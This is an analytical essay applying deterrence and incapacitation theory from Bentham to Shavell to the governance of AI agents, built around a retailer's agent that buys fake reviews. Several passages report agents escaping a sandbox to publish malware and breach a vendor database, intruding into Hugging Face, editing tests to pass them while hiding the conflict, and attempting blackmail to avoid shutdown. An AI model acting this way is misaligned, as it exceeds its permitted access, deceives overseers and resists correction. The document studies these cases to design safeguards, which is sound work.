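# Restricting what AI agents can do when no penalty would deter them

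## Deterrence, incapacitation and what changes when the actor is an AI agent

Law has two main ways of preventing harm. Deterrence uses the threat of a penalty to make a harmful act not worth committing, while incapacitation removes the ability to commit it, whatever the actor's motives. Both ideas were developed around human offenders but are now relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code environment or an account. Incapacitation matters more for agents than for most people and firms because an agent may own nothing, may not respond to the prospect of a penalty, and may act unnoticed.

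Suppose a small online retailer runs an agent with a web browser and a payment account, and instructs it to raise the shop's average customer rating. The retailer is the agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and that the law can hold to account. Answering complaints and replacing faulty goods would raise the rating honestly but slowly. The agent could instead buy a batch of fake five-star reviews for a few hundred dollars and raise the rating within a day. It would "gain" from the purchase only in the sense that it would score better on the measure its operator set. The purchase would harm competing shops and customers who trust the reviews.

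A legislator who wants to stop a shop's AI agent from buying reviews could threaten a fine. Alternatively, someone could set up the payment account to pay only the shop's regular suppliers. An attempt to buy reviews would then fail, whether or not the fine would have deterred the agent.

The nearest documented parallel comes from a security exercise at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of agent incidents. Anthropic had told an agent built on the model Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The agent tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a registration. Both attempts failed, so it could not pay, but the open connection let it register another way. It then published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems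 installed, and reached a real security vendor's database. The agent's written reasoning stated repeatedly that it was in a simulation, so its actions are much clearer than its reasons for them.

### From Bentham to the economics of crime

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected penalty at least as large as its gain. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If one offence in four leads to a $4,000 fine, the expected penalty is $1,000, which should deter anyone who decides by average outcomes from an offence worth less than that. The legal reference site FindLaw credits the underlying rule, a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

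Incapacitation also goes back to Bentham. Morelli (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Incapacitation*, writes that Bentham saw controlling conduct as the main purpose of punishment. Punishment could act on the offender's will, which he called reformation, on the offender's physical power, which he called disablement, or on other people by example. Elsewhere Bentham contrasted an offender who can no longer commit the offence with one who no longer wants to and one who still wants to but does not dare. Prison and execution are the standard forms of disablement. Morelli counts parole as a weaker form because it limits where an offender may go.

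Economists have mostly studied deterrence rather than incapacitation. Shavell (2014) notes in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* that Bentham and the earlier Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria analysed deterrence at length but mentioned incapacitation only in passing. The modern literature begins with a 1968 article by Gary Becker, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Becker argued that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motivation. Becker claimed that his framework could absorb the older aims of vengeance, deterrence, compensation and rehabilitation, but he did not include incapacitation among them.

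In *On the Usefulness of Controlling Individuals* (1981), Isaac Ehrlich described deterrence as a change in the "price of crime" for every actual or potential offender, much as a tax changes the price of a good. Incapacitation leaves that price unchanged and takes some convicted offenders out of the market. Others may then take their place. In Shavell's illustration of Ehrlich's point, the state imprisons car thieves and new thieves appear because the demand for stolen cars remains.

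Shavell proposed a separate rule for incapacitation in 1987. As Miceli (2009) summarizes it in *Deterrence and Incapacitation Models of Criminal Punishment*, the state should hold an offender for as long as the harm expected from release exceeds the cost of imprisonment. Miceli adds that this model does not explain why people offend. That is a gap in a theory of human crime, but it is closer to an advantage for software, because the rule can be applied even when the software's motives are obscure or may not exist.

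Prison both deters and incapacitates, whereas a fine, as Miceli (2009) observes in *Deterrence and Incapacitation*, cannot incapacitate anyone. Because prison does both, the two effects are hard to tell apart in crime statistics. Kessler and Levitt separated them by looking at when crime fell after California lengthened its sentences for certain serious crimes. A longer sentence incapacitates no one until the old sentence would have ended, so any earlier fall in crime has to come from deterrence. Miceli reports that crime fell more for the affected offences than for others within a year, and that the fall over three years was twice as large as in the first. Both effects therefore seem to be real for human offenders. It is much less clear whether threats would work on AI agents, which, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, do not by default value money or personal freedom.

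### Restriction before and after an offence

Prison incapacitates people only after they are convicted, and some harm has always happened by then. This is true even in Shavell's model, where people live for two periods and may commit a crime in each, because prison prevents a person's second crime only if the state caught them for the first.

Several proposals for agents keep this order of events. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers disabling or deregistering agents that break the law, barring them from certain activities, and modifying or destroying them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates fines, debarment and imprisonment into score penalties for agents that learn from rewards and into operating limits for agents built on language models. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together,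 caps how fast a misbehaving agent may act. For agents that keep no memory between sessions, the protocol treats the cap as containment and does not rely on it to deter them.

The same technical measure can also serve as a threat. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models caps on electricity and computing power, and the loss of internet access, as sanctions that a government can threaten to impose on an AI system indifferent to human welfare. In the model, a credible threat makes trade a better option for the system than theft. A cap on computing power therefore deters while the government only threatens it, and incapacitates once the government imposes it on an offender. A cap in place since the agent's first day fits neither description, because it applies whether or not the agent ever offends.

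Revoking an agent's access after an offence also has a weakness that prison does not, because the operator can start another copy. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses whether sanctioned operators should be able to create "new" agents at all. It also describes arrangements in which an agent inherits its creator's reputation, so that operators can't escape a sanction as easily by starting a new agent.

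Sanctions can also be delayed because it takes time to trace harm to an agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that about 700 agents took part and that the main intrusion ran from 10 to 12 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, so any sanction on them would have come more than a week after the harm.

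A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Unlike a legal penalty, it applies before the agent does anything. The operator sets it up in advance, no court has to establish fault, and every copy of the agent that runs inside it meets the same limits. How many copies a restriction covers depends on who imposes it. An operator's spending limit binds only that operator's agents, but if a developer removes a body of knowledge from a model before release, every operator receives the model without it.

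Human societies also restrict people in advance, by means other than prison. Ehrlich counted locks, guards and burglar alarms among the private precautions that reduce the return on crime. Situational crime prevention, a programme in criminology, applies the same idea by changing the setting so that an offence takes more effort or carries more risk. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that this approach and the related theory of criminal opportunity apply to AI agents with little modification, because both set motive aside. Their evidence consists of incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, so it supports the fit of the theory but cannot measure how well any remedy works. The analogy with locks is also imperfect, because a lock protects one target from everybody, while a sandbox surrounds one actor and protects everything outside.

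A court imprisons someone who, as far as it can tell, has already done harm. An operator who restricts an agent in advance lacks the information a conviction provides, and so restricts a great deal of harmless work along with the harmful. In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access open during 122 runs of cyber-security evaluations, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Closing the connection would also have restricted the other 112 runs.

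Developers can put the same model through the same situation again, which gives them a kind of evidence no court has. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that when Anthropic repeated its incidents this way, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 percent of runs and newer models in about 30 percent. Such rates give a developer some basis for restricting a model before any copy of it has harmed an outsider, though the developer cannot tell from them what a particular agent will do on a given occasion.

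A penalty can still deter the operator, even when it can't deter the agent. *Deliberative Curation* notes that frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act hold the deployer of a system responsible however autonomously the agent acts. A retailer who fears a fine for fake reviews therefore has a reason to limit what the agent can do with the payment account.

### Four kinds of restriction

From here on, "restriction" means any technical limit on what an agent can reach, do, spend or know. It excludes training that gives an agent better aims, the counterpart of Bentham's reformation. *Superintelligence and Law* discusses agents designed to comply with the law even without sanctions. A restriction is meant to hold even if that design fails.

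Isolation confines the agent to a sandbox and limits its network connections and computing power. The retailer's agent might be able to reach only the shop's own website and mailbox, so it would never come into contact with anyone who sells reviews.

Tool permissions determine what the agent may do with the systems it can reach. For example, the payment account might allow payments only to listed suppliers, up to a small daily total, and require the retailer's approval for any others.

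Monitoring with automatic interruption allows the agent a wider range of actions. A separate program examines those actions, and sometimes the agent's written reasoning, and halts the work when something looks harmful. For the retailer, the program has to halt the work before the payment goes out.

Developers can remove hazardous knowledge from the model itself, either by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or by training the finished model further so that it loses that knowledge. This would not help in the retailer's case, because buying fake reviews takes no special expertise, but it may help prevent harms such as biological weapons, where expertise is one of the obstacles.

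Each kind of restriction can be judged by how reliably it prevents the harmful act, how much it reduces the agent's usefulness, and whether it drives people to less restricted systems. A reliable restriction works even when the agent arrives at the act by a route nobody foresaw. Usefulness falls when the agent can no longer finish some tasks, people have to wait for approvals, or a monitor stops harmless actions by mistake. On the last point, Morelli observes that when the police jail a gang member, a new recruit often fills the vacancy. Similarly, if the restricted agent is too slow and the retailer switches to a rival product with unrestricted use of the payment account, the shop could still get its fake reviews.

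## Testing whether any feasible penalty would deter the agent

If a fine would stop the retailer's agent from buying fake reviews, the agent could keep full use of its payment account and get on with its harmless work. A penalty D deters an act with gain b only if

pD ≥ b

where p is the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the act and attributes it to the right actor, so that a penalty can follow.

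Suppose the fake reviews are worth $10,000 to the shop and the largest fine a court may impose is $20,000. If the authorities trace one purchase in twenty, p is 0.05 and the expected penalty is 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000, a tenth of the gain. The legislature would have to raise the fine to $200,000 to deter the purchase. If the fine cannot go above $20,000, the authorities would have to trace half of all such purchases, because 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000.

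The inequality applies only if the gain and the penalty both matter to whoever decides. Both are sums of money for the retailer, but for the agent, b is progress towards the goal its operator set, and a penalty matters only to the extent that it reduces that progress. A fine that the retailer pays out of next year's profits does not lower the shop's rating, so D may be zero for the agent, however large the fine.

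### Where the test fails for an agent

In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, soniafpearson points out that AI agents cannot legally hold assets. An agent therefore has no money of its own to pay a fine. The money in the payment account belongs to the retailer. A court could empty the account, but this would hinder the agent only if it needed money to finish its task.

Fines would not deter an agent even if it owned money, because agents do not by default value money or freedom, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents*. He doubts for the same reason that a damaged reputation would deter them. He adds that agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. If a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy because it has never met the situation before, threatening it with a fine will not improve its answer.

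Copying makes it hard to target a penalty. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins share the same aims and don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the punishment while Betty carries on, and only punishing both would work. Copies of an agent may resemble either pair. If a court deletes one of a hundred copies working toward the same goal, the other ninety-nine can continue.

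Attribution can fail even when the harm is obvious. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose AI assistant tries to improve a slow internet connection and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Several companies' agents took part, some of those agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection. The people who make and use agents also have a reason to keep them hard to trace, since they could be held liable for any agent traced back to them.

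Finally, the operator may give the agent a goal that no penalty can affect. If the retailer asks for a rating of 4.8 by Friday and the agent's work ends that day, a sanction on Monday comes too late to affect the goal. A goal with no upper limit causes a similar problem, because whatever the fixed value of D, some act may bring a larger gain.

### How language models respond to threatened penalties

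These arguments concern what agents should do in principle. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 looked at what language models actually do, and the results fit neither an offender who weighs penalties against gains nor one who ignores penalties altogether.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) came closest to testing the inequality. Twelve language models, most of them open-weight, each acted as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation in the model's instructions covered purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate, while the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

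The instructions either mentioned no fine or described one of three:

| Fine | Stated chance of an audit | Detection probability at which the fine offsets the $2,400 saving |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "Unlikely" | 1 |
| $4,800 | "Possible" | 0.5 |
| $7,200 | "Likely" | 0.33 |

When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. Adding the smallest fine lowered compliance in seven of the twelve. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 percent and Gemma 4 31B from 100 to 48 percent, while five models stayed at 100. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they saw the fine as the price of being late.

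A penalty well above the gain did not reliably secure compliance either. In another version, the instructions described the largest fine but also said that certification was not mandatory. Four models still chose a certified supplier every time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 18 percent of trials and GLM 4.7 Flash in 27 percent. This version combines a strong penalty with explicit permission, so it cannot isolate the effect of the penalty, but it is evidence that these models do not simply compare pD with b. The fine would also have fallen on the company, so the experiment measures how far a model weighs its operator's losses, not how it would respond to a loss of its own.

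In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) varied the apparent chance of detection instead. They note that, according to research on human offenders, the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the sanction. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either by editing the test file or writing a special case for the faulty test. In half of the 600 episodes, the instructions included a warning that a human auditor would review every file change.

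Two Claude models never cheated, with or without the auditor warning. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. The warning's effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Ozer and Nti also used a threat of shutdown, as a source of pressure and not as a punishment for cheating, and it had no reliable effect either. The result is only limited evidence against deterrence, because the warning raised the probability of discovery but attached no penalty to it.

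In a follow-up, Ozer and Nti added one sentence stating that the specification takes priority over a conflicting test. No model cheated in any of the 280 episodes, including models that had previously cheated most of the time. At least some of the cheating therefore came from conflicting instructions, a conflict the operator could have resolved in advance. This supports Kolt's point that a threat often addresses the wrong problem.

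The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on what a model says about itself. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when Ozer and Nti gave it written dilemmas, yet it had the highest cheating rate of the five models. The three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95 percent of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27 percent. The purchasing assistants were more open, and their stated reasoning mentioned the rule they were breaking in 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations. An operator who reads an agent's reasoning may therefore achieve a much higher p than one who reads only its final report.

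Games with sanctions come closer to testing the loss of an agent's own assets. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of an endowment to contribute to a common pool, which grows and is then shared equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes in full, but each player earns more by contributing less. Some versions let players spend part of their own money to punish others. This option raises contributions in human experiments. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that sanctions did not follow the human pattern. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the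 punishment it gave in the next.

Other games are harder to interpret. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), some models contributed as much as humans, but they enforced cooperation mainly through rewards, whereas people punished about 1.7 times for every reward. This shows how models sanction others but doesn't show whether sanctions work on the models themselves. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents became more cooperative after punishment. But the researchers had assigned each agent its strategy in advance, and the agents that changed were playing "reluctant cooperators". The change is therefore better evidence that the models followed their assigned roles than that the punishment deterred them.

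### Building the penalty into the agent

One reply is to design agents that respond to penalties. In *Hard AI Crime*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) discuss cases such as a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. The law cannot legitimately punish anyone then, because the designer is not at fault and the agent is not an appropriate target of blame. They argue that the law can still deter the agent if the agent treats criminal sanctions as costs when it chooses what to do. They call such an agent a *machina economica*, after the *homo economicus* of economic theory.

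A related project, the Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime*, compares AI agents to children, who may act intentionally without being culpable. With agents, unlike children, people can intervene in the decision-making beforehand, for example with an "AI deterrence formula". The project proposes punishing only people who fail to install such a mechanism or who delegate to an agent carelessly.

Whether a built-in penalty counts as deterrence depends on how the developer builds it. A developer could penalize harmful acts during training until the model stopped choosing them. The model would then avoid those acts even if the legislature abolished the fine, and it might not respond if the legislature doubled it. Such training is closer to what Bentham called reformation than to deterrence. It can also generalise badly. Arbel and colleagues compare it to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors, which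 may teach the puppy only to avoid the living room.

Alternatively, the developer could have the agent estimate the expected penalty for each option when it chooses, using current fines and detection rates. A change in the law would then change the agent's conduct without retraining, which is deterrence in the ordinary sense. But the expected penalty could still be too low to deter the agent. With a gain of 10, a fine of 20 and a detection probability of 0.05, it would correctly put the expected penalty at 1 and buy the reviews. To prevent the purchase, the developer would have to enter an expected penalty of at least 10, whatever the real chance of detection. That figure would reflect the developer's decision to forbid the purchase, which a plain prohibition would express more directly.

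A numerical penalty has one advantage over a prohibition, because it lets an agent commit a minor breach to avoid a much greater harm. But the purchasing experiment suggests that some models will treat a rule as optional once breaking it carries a numerical penalty.

### Giving the agent something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would change the agent's legal position instead of its design. They consider future systems that match human abilities, plan strategically and pursue goals people do not share. Under present law, a company would own such a system and have good reason to switch it off or reprogram it, and the system would have good reason to resist. In their model, this is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace. Threatening further sanctions adds little deterrence,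 because the system already expects to be shut down.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injury. Each trade would benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more would give an AI system something to lose, which a court could then threaten to take away. They don't claim that these rights would be enough, and they expect the law to need further duties.

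However, an agent with its own interests may stop serving its operator's. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that programming an AI to care about its own resources would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. For example, a retailer's agent with its own bank account might choose suppliers who pay it a commission. Similarly, an agent that valued its freedom would have a motive to resist being switched off.

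In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its legal acts would carry a digital certificate, so that a victim could trace the act to the A-corp and from there to its human owners. The agents in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power for their goals, so they would share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. The survivors would be stable units with consistent aims, and liability would take away resources they needed.

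The proposal is the most complete of the replies because it addresses ownership, copying and attribution together. It still assumes that agents respond to incentives, as Arbel and colleagues argue any capable goal-directed system does. They invite sceptics to try an online simulation of language models facing different legal incentives. Okamoto and colleagues' results suggest that agents respond far less regularly than the theory requires, although none of their purchasing agents had its own assets at stake.

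An A-corp must have an identifiable human owner, so the scheme doesn't cover agents without one, which soniafpearson observes are the hardest cases. An agent could also keep its wealth out of reach by paying a person to open an account for it. An agent willing to register was probably mostly law-abiding to begin with, as soniafpearson concedes.

Some legal scholars, notably Gabriel Hallevy, would hold AI systems criminally liable much as the law holds corporations liable. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) reaches a more cautious conclusion. It opens with Random Darknet Shopper, a program built for an art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week and spent it on an online marketplace. After the program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, Swiss police seized it and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

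Abbott and Sarch think there is a coherent case for punishing an AI system when it in effect commits a crime and no person is culpable. Punishment might have some general deterrent effect and would express condemnation. They still reject it, because it would require radical legal change and could confuse legal concepts, affect other parties and gradually extend rights to machines. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with wider civil liability. Their objection would stand even if punishment did deter AI systems. It is weakest when no person with something to lose can be found, because their alternative would then fail too.

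### Penalties on the operator

For most agents now in use, the penalty that matters is the one on the operator, and the agent need not understand it. Suppose the retailer's agent, left unrestricted, has a 20 percent chance each year of causing a serious breach from which the retailer gains nothing. The authorities would trace half of such breaches and fine the retailer $200,000, so the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $20,000 a year. If a payment limit would prevent the breach, the retailer would accept one costing less than $20,000 a year.

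This deterrent fails if the retailer cannot pay. An actor is judgment-proof when it has so little to lose that even the largest available penalty cannot match the harm or the gain. Steven Shavell analysed the problem in 1986 and found, in soniafpearson's summary, that liability deters only up to the value of the assets a court can seize. If the retailer owns 30, its expected loss falls from 20 to 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3. A payment limit that costs 5 a year is then no longer worthwhile to the retailer, although the danger to everybody else is unchanged.

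Agents make the problem worse because they are cheap to copy. An operator with assets of 20 might run twenty copies, each of which commits an offence worth 10, for a total gain of 200. If the operator pays out the profits before being fined, a court can still take only 20, so even certain detection would not deter the operator.

A legislature could require operators to hold capital or insurance in proportion to the harm their agents might cause. This raises the largest penalty that can be collected, but it works like a tax on legitimate use. soniafpearson gives the example of an 80 percent capital requirement on American banks, which would push lending towards less regulated firms. The amount of capital an agent needs is also hard to calculate, because its balance sheet may not show all the risks it has taken on.

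If nobody can identify the operator, p is zero and no amount of capital elsewhere helps. The operator may have died, be hidden behind a shell company, or be in a country such as North Korea that does not cooperate with foreign courts. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* borrows a remedy from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court might similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. A ship is easier to seize because it has to enter a port and cannot be copied. Companies that rent out computing power are the nearest equivalent of a port, and they could refuse to serve unregistered agents, but someone who owns the hardware could avoid that check.

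Legislators have so far concentrated on developers, who are easier to find. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover certain risks from models whose conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

An operator who does fear a fine still has to change the agent's behaviour. Telling the agent about the fine is unreliable, since seven of the twelve models that Okamoto and colleagues tested became less compliant when the instructions mentioned a small fine. A limit on the payment account doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the threat.

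### Losing access as a penalty

An agent that owns nothing still needs computing power, a network connection and its accounts to do its task, so the threat of losing them can matter to it when a fine may not. Let V be the value to the agent's goal of keeping its access after the present act. The threat deters the agent if pV ≥ b, where p is the probability of detection and b is the act's value to the agent's goal. Suppose the retailer's agent will be working on the shop's rating all year, and V is 60 on a scale where the fake reviews are worth 10. If the probability of detection is 0.2, the expected loss is 12, so buying the reviews is not worthwhile. Near the end of the year V might be only 15, and the expected loss would then be 3, which is too small to deter the agent.

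The threat also gives the agent a reason to hide an offence. If concealment would cut the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.05, the expected loss would fall from 12 to 3. The purchase would then leave the agent better off as long as concealment reduced its gain by less than 7. A larger V deters more strongly, but it also increases the agent's gain from avoiding detection. Threatening to remove access therefore works best when the operator has records that the agent cannot alter.

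The timing of a restriction also matters. If the operator announces that it will cut off the agent next month whatever happens, behaving well no longer protects anything the agent would have had after that date. The agent may even have a reason to act sooner, while it still has the means. The problem is most extreme when the agent already expects to be shut down. If the chance of shutdown is already 90 percent, the threat puts only a tenth of V at stake. With V at 60 and p at 0.2, the expected loss falls from 12 to 1.2. Salib and Goldstein expect advanced systems to face this situation under present law.

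There is some evidence that models can respond badly to such threats. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, although the researchers had built the simulations to create conflicts between the systems' goals. An operator who wants the threat to deter should let an agent that behaves well keep its access. If the operator intends to restrict the agent regardless, warning it in advance will not deter it and may do harm.

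### Three verdicts

Let L be the largest loss that a feasible penalty could impose, as valued by whoever can prevent the act, which may be the agent or its operator. Comparing L with b has three possible results.

An agent is deterrable if pL ≥ b at the present detection probability. Typically, the operator is known and solvent, there are reliable records of what the agent did, and the fine is large enough to make the operator prevent the act. The agent's indifference to money doesn't matter in such a case. Restricting a deterrable agent may still be worthwhile, depending on the restriction's drawbacks.

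An agent is deterrable only at high enforcement cost if the expected penalty pL is below the gain b but the full penalty L is not. The fake reviews in the first example are such a case. The largest fine is 20 and the gain is 10, so the authorities would have to raise the detection probability p from 0.05 to at least 0.5 and trace ten times as many purchases as they do now. Registration, digital certificates and A-corps can raise p, and capital requirements can raise L, but each imposes costs on operators whose agents would have done no harm.

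An agent can't be deterred if L is below b, because it would gain more than it lost even if detection were certain. This is true of an operator with 20 to lose and 200 to gain, and of an agent with no traceable operator, no assets that it values and no further use for its access once the task is done. Threats addressed to a model also can't deter it if its behaviour doesn't vary with the size or likelihood of a penalty, although a penalty on a solvent operator may still lead the operator to restrict the model.

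## Calculating when restriction is worth its cost

Sometimes the authorities could deter an offence only by catching many more offenders than they do now. They can pay for the extra detection, or they can make the few they already catch unable to offend. Shavell compares the costs of these policies in a two-period model, which he released as a working paper in 2014 and published in a journal in 2015.

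### Shavell's two-period model

In the model, everyone lives for two periods and may commit one crime in each. A crime brings the offender a gain b and causes a larger harm h. The police catch an offender with probability p. The state may then imprison a young offender for one or two periods, or an old one for one period. Each period in prison causes the prisoner suffering d and costs the state k. The state also spends c(p) on detection, an amount that rises with p.

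The state chooses p and the sentences to minimise total social cost, which is h − b for every crime, plus d + k for every period someone spends in prison, plus c(p). Shavell's main example uses b = 10, d = 20, k = 5 and h = 100.

An old person who commits a crime gains 10 but risks one period in prison, which causes 20 in suffering. The threat of prison works only if 20p is at least 10, so p, the probability of imprisonment, must be at least 0.5. A young person risks two periods in prison, which cause 40 in suffering, and would also miss the chance to commit a second crime worth 10. The threat deters the young if 50p is at least 10, so a p of 0.2 is enough.

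Between 0.2 and 0.5, the state can deter the young but not the old. It then does best to leave old offenders unpunished, because prison would neither deter them nor prevent a later crime. Below 0.2, the threat of prison deters nobody, and prison is useful only for incapacitation.

An incapacitating sentence has to cover both periods. The young offender has already committed the first crime when the police arrive, so prison can prevent only the second. Imprisonment is worthwhile if

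2(d + k) < h − b

In the example, two periods in prison cost 2 × 25 = 50, while preventing the second crime saves 100 − 10 = 90. If h were 40 instead of 100, the saving would be 30, which is less than the cost of prison, and the state should imprison nobody at these low detection rates.

This condition does not depend on the probability of detection. Even if the police caught one offender in a hundred, imprisoning that one would save a net 40. By contrast, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out in *Public Enforcement of Law* that a deterrent penalty generally has to rise as the chance of detection falls. They apply the same reasoning about incapacitation to measures other than prison, such as taking away a driving licence or a firm's right to operate in a particular field.

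### When deterrence is possible but too expensive

Shavell's main point is that the state may do better to incapacitate even people whom a threat would deter, because deterring them may require a detection rate that costs too much. He illustrates this by assuming that detection costs 1 at a rate of 0.1, 88 at 0.2 and 179 at 0.5.

| Policy | p | Cost of detection | Cost of crime and prison | Total |
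|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Imprison the young offenders whom the police catch | 0.1 | 1 | 176 | 177 |
| Deter the young | 0.2 | 88 | 90 | 178 |
| Deter everyone | 0.5 | 179 | 0 | 179 |

Incapacitation has the lowest total. Both deterrence policies are still better than no enforcement, so if prison had no incapacitating effect, the state should deter the young.

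The margins are thin, and Shavell produced them by choosing a detection cost that rises steeply once the probability of detection, p, exceeds 0.1. If detection at p = 0.2 cost 80 instead of 88, deterring the young would lower the total to 170 and be the best policy. The example therefore shows that the case can arise, but not how often it does.

Incapacitation also prevents very little crime here, because all the young still commit their first crime and prison prevents only a tenth of the second crimes. This matters more as the harm, h, grows. If h were 1,000, incapacitation at p = 0.1 would leave a total cost of 1,887, compared with 179 for deterring everyone. Shavell shows that complete deterrence is always best for deterrable people once h is high enough.

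That result depends on prison starting only after a crime. A sandbox or payment limit can also prevent an agent's first harmful act, so a larger harm strengthens the case for restricting agents, provided the restriction works.

### What unlimited fines would change

Incapacitation would bring no gain if courts could impose fines of any size and offenders could pay them. Miceli (2009), in *Deterred or Detained?*, reaches this result in a model where offenders live indefinitely and commit crimes whenever they are free, unless a penalty deters them. The best fine in the model is Bentham's h/p, the harm divided by the probability of being caught, which deters everyone except people who gain more from offending than the harm they cause. The model counts their gains as part of social welfare, so their offences leave society better off on balance and imprisoning them would be wasteful.

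The result fails when an offender's wealth is below h/p. Suppose the retailer's fake reviews cause $30,000 of harm and the authorities trace one purchase in twenty. The fine would have to be $600,000, which few small shops could pay. With a lower fine, some people will offend even though the harm exceeds their gain, and incapacitation may then be worthwhile.

Restrictions on agents would remain even if fines were unlimited, because a retailer who expected to pay for all the harm would still choose a payment limit that cost less than the harm it prevented. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same effect in firms, where an employer who expects a fine equal to the harm has the right incentive to control its staff.

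### Prevention compared with later sanctions

The state can intervene before an act, after it, or only once it has caused harm. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies legal methods by this timing, by the type of sanction and by who enforces them. Shavell follows the same outline in a 2003 book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, where the choice of timing depends on information, how well sanctions work and administrative cost.

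Early intervention is more attractive when the state knows more than the person acting. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of a later penalty will not make them careful. If the state knows less, it does better to wait. For example, it may not be able to tell which gun owners will threaten somebody, so it may punish those who brandish a gun instead of stopping everyone from carrying one.

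A developer that has run a model through thousands of test situations knows much more than a retailer about how often the model misbehaves, but the retailer knows which payments the shop normally makes. This favours having the developer build in general restrictions and the retailer list the suppliers that the agent may pay.

Sanctions work badly when offenders are hard to identify or have little to lose. In Shavell's example, a fence may be the best way to protect a reservoir if the authorities would rarely catch polluters. Similarly, a court order may be the best way to control a firm that could do great harm but has few assets.

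A penalty for a dangerous act can deter people whom a penalty for harm would not. Suppose an act is worth 50 to a person and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state penalizes only the harm, the threat deters only someone with at least 500 to lose, because 10 percent of 500 is 50. If the state penalizes the act and the penalty is certain, it deters anyone with at least 50 to lose. A legislature could apply this to AI agents by fining any retailer whose agent has an unlimited payment account, whether or not the agent has done harm. A shop with few assets might ignore a small risk of a ruinous judgment but respond to a modest fine that inspectors reliably impose.

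Restriction can cost more or less to administer than penalties. A fence around a reservoir may cost much less than police patrols, but Shavell calls it absurdly expensive to prevent bad driving by putting a police officer in every car. For AI agents, a payment limit is closer in cost to the fence, while having a person watch an agent's every action is closer to the officer in every car.

### A condition for agents

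Shavell's condition can be adapted to agents as follows, purely as an illustration and with invented figures. An operator should restrict an agent when

r·q·h > u + k

where q is the chance of a harmful act in one task, h is the harm from such an act, and r is the share of harmful acts that the restriction blocks. On the right, u is the usefulness lost per task and k is the cost per task of running the restriction. This k has nothing to do with Shavell's cost of prison.

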